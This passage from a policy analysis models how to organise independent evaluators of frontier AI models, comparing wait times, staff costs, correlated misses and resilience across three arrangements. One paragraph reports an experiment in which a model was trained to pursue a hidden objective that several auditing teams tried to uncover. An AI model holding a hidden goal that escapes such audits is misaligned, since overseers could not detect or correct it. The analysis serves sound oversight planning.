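Here *m* is the chance that one reviewer misses the fault, and *r* is the correlation between reviewers' misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same faults.

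| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Nobody has measured either number for frontier evaluators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment that suggests how misses could become correlated. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Several succeeded, largely because they had samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Two evaluators who lack the same access may therefore both miss a fault, however independent they are in other ways. Using the same tests could have the same effect.

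Second reviews take a lot of staff time for each extra fault they find. Suppose six of the 24 models or risk areas that get a full first review each year have a serious fault. One reviewer would miss 1.2 of these on average. Reviewing all 24 again would take 144 person-months and reduce the misses to 0.24 if the reviewers' errors were independent, or 0.72 if their correlation were 0.5. Each additional fault found would take 150 person-months in the first case and 300 in the second.

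Giving just one case in five a second review would add five full reviews a year, for a total of 31 against a capacity of 32. At 97 percent utilisation, the average wait in the shared queue would rise to about 45 weeks. A fifth team would bring it back to 2.7 weeks, so a planner who wants second reviews should hire that team before introducing them.

### Comparing the three arrangements

The table compares ways to organise the four original teams. The assumed workloads are 12 person-months a year to build a common set of tests, one more person-month for each team that has to learn tests another team built for all of them, and six for an intake office. Other staff do this work. The assumed correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5 inside a central body, 0.25 between evaluators who share standards and some tests, and 0 between evaluators with nothing in common.

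| | One central body | Separate evaluators | Separate evaluators with shared intake and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 4.5 weeks | 24 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Cost per year | 168 person-months | 204 person-months | 178 person-months |
| Faults missed by one reviewer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Faults missed by both, if a second team checks | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| If one organisation fails | All 26 reviews stop | Six or seven reviews a year have no reviewer | The other three can finish 24 of the 26 |

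On these numbers, separate evaluators with shared intake and standards are the best choice. They cost about 6 percent more than a central body, but the wait is the same and a shared mistake or a closure poses less risk. An outside body can set the standards. The Health Research Authority's *UK REC Policy document* (2026), for example, explains that British law requires the authority to publish requirements for ethics committees and monitor their compliance.

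There is a realistic risk that a reviewer will fail. When Coast IRB lost its clients' confidence after approving GAO's fictitious device, about 300 active studies and 3,000 investigators were affected, according to PharmaTimes' *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship*. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB closes doors after GAO sting* (2009) reported that Coast arranged to transfer the studies to other accredited boards. The transfer was possible because other boards could take them.

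If one of four AI evaluation teams at 80 percent utilisation closed, the backlog would grow by two reviews a year, even if the other three shared the work perfectly. With five teams, the loss of one would leave the remaining four about 80 percent busy. The fifth team would also provide capacity for second reviews, but after a closure evaluators would have to suspend these until they had replaced the lost team.

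A reasonable version of the plan therefore has five teams from separate organisations, a shared intake, and second reviews for one case in five. The workload comes to 493 person-months a year. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests paying for repeat work from a protected reserve, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Without such a reserve, second reviews would probably be the first work cut in a busy year.

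### Assumptions that would reverse the ranking

Spare capacity would make separate queues more attractive. At 50 percent utilisation, the average wait is six weeks with separate queues and about half a week with a shared one. A planner who could accept six weeks might prefer evaluators with nothing in common, since they are the least likely to miss the same fault. Keeping utilisation at 50 percent would take more than six teams for the same 26 reviews, and the field probably cannot supply that many yet.

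With strict specialisation, the central body and the shared intake would lose their speed advantage. All three arrangements would then have a 24-week wait, so the choice between them would depend on cost and missed faults. Company preferences could have the same effect, because the evaluators would in practice have separate queues again if each company admitted only one of them to its offices.

A central body would be better for classified tests, or if several governments accepted its result in place of their own reviews. Shared intake would lose much of its advantage over a central body if all the evaluators used identical tests, because the correlation between their misses would rise towards or above 0.5.

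The waiting times are less certain when evaluation is voluntary, because the formulas assume that every model joins the queue and stays there. *Pooled vs. Dedicated Queues when Customers Are Delay-Sensitive* proves that when customers can see the queue and choose whether to join, pooling can lengthen the average time they spend in the system, particularly when demand is heavy and they value the service highly. The intake office should therefore record how many companies withdrew or never booked.
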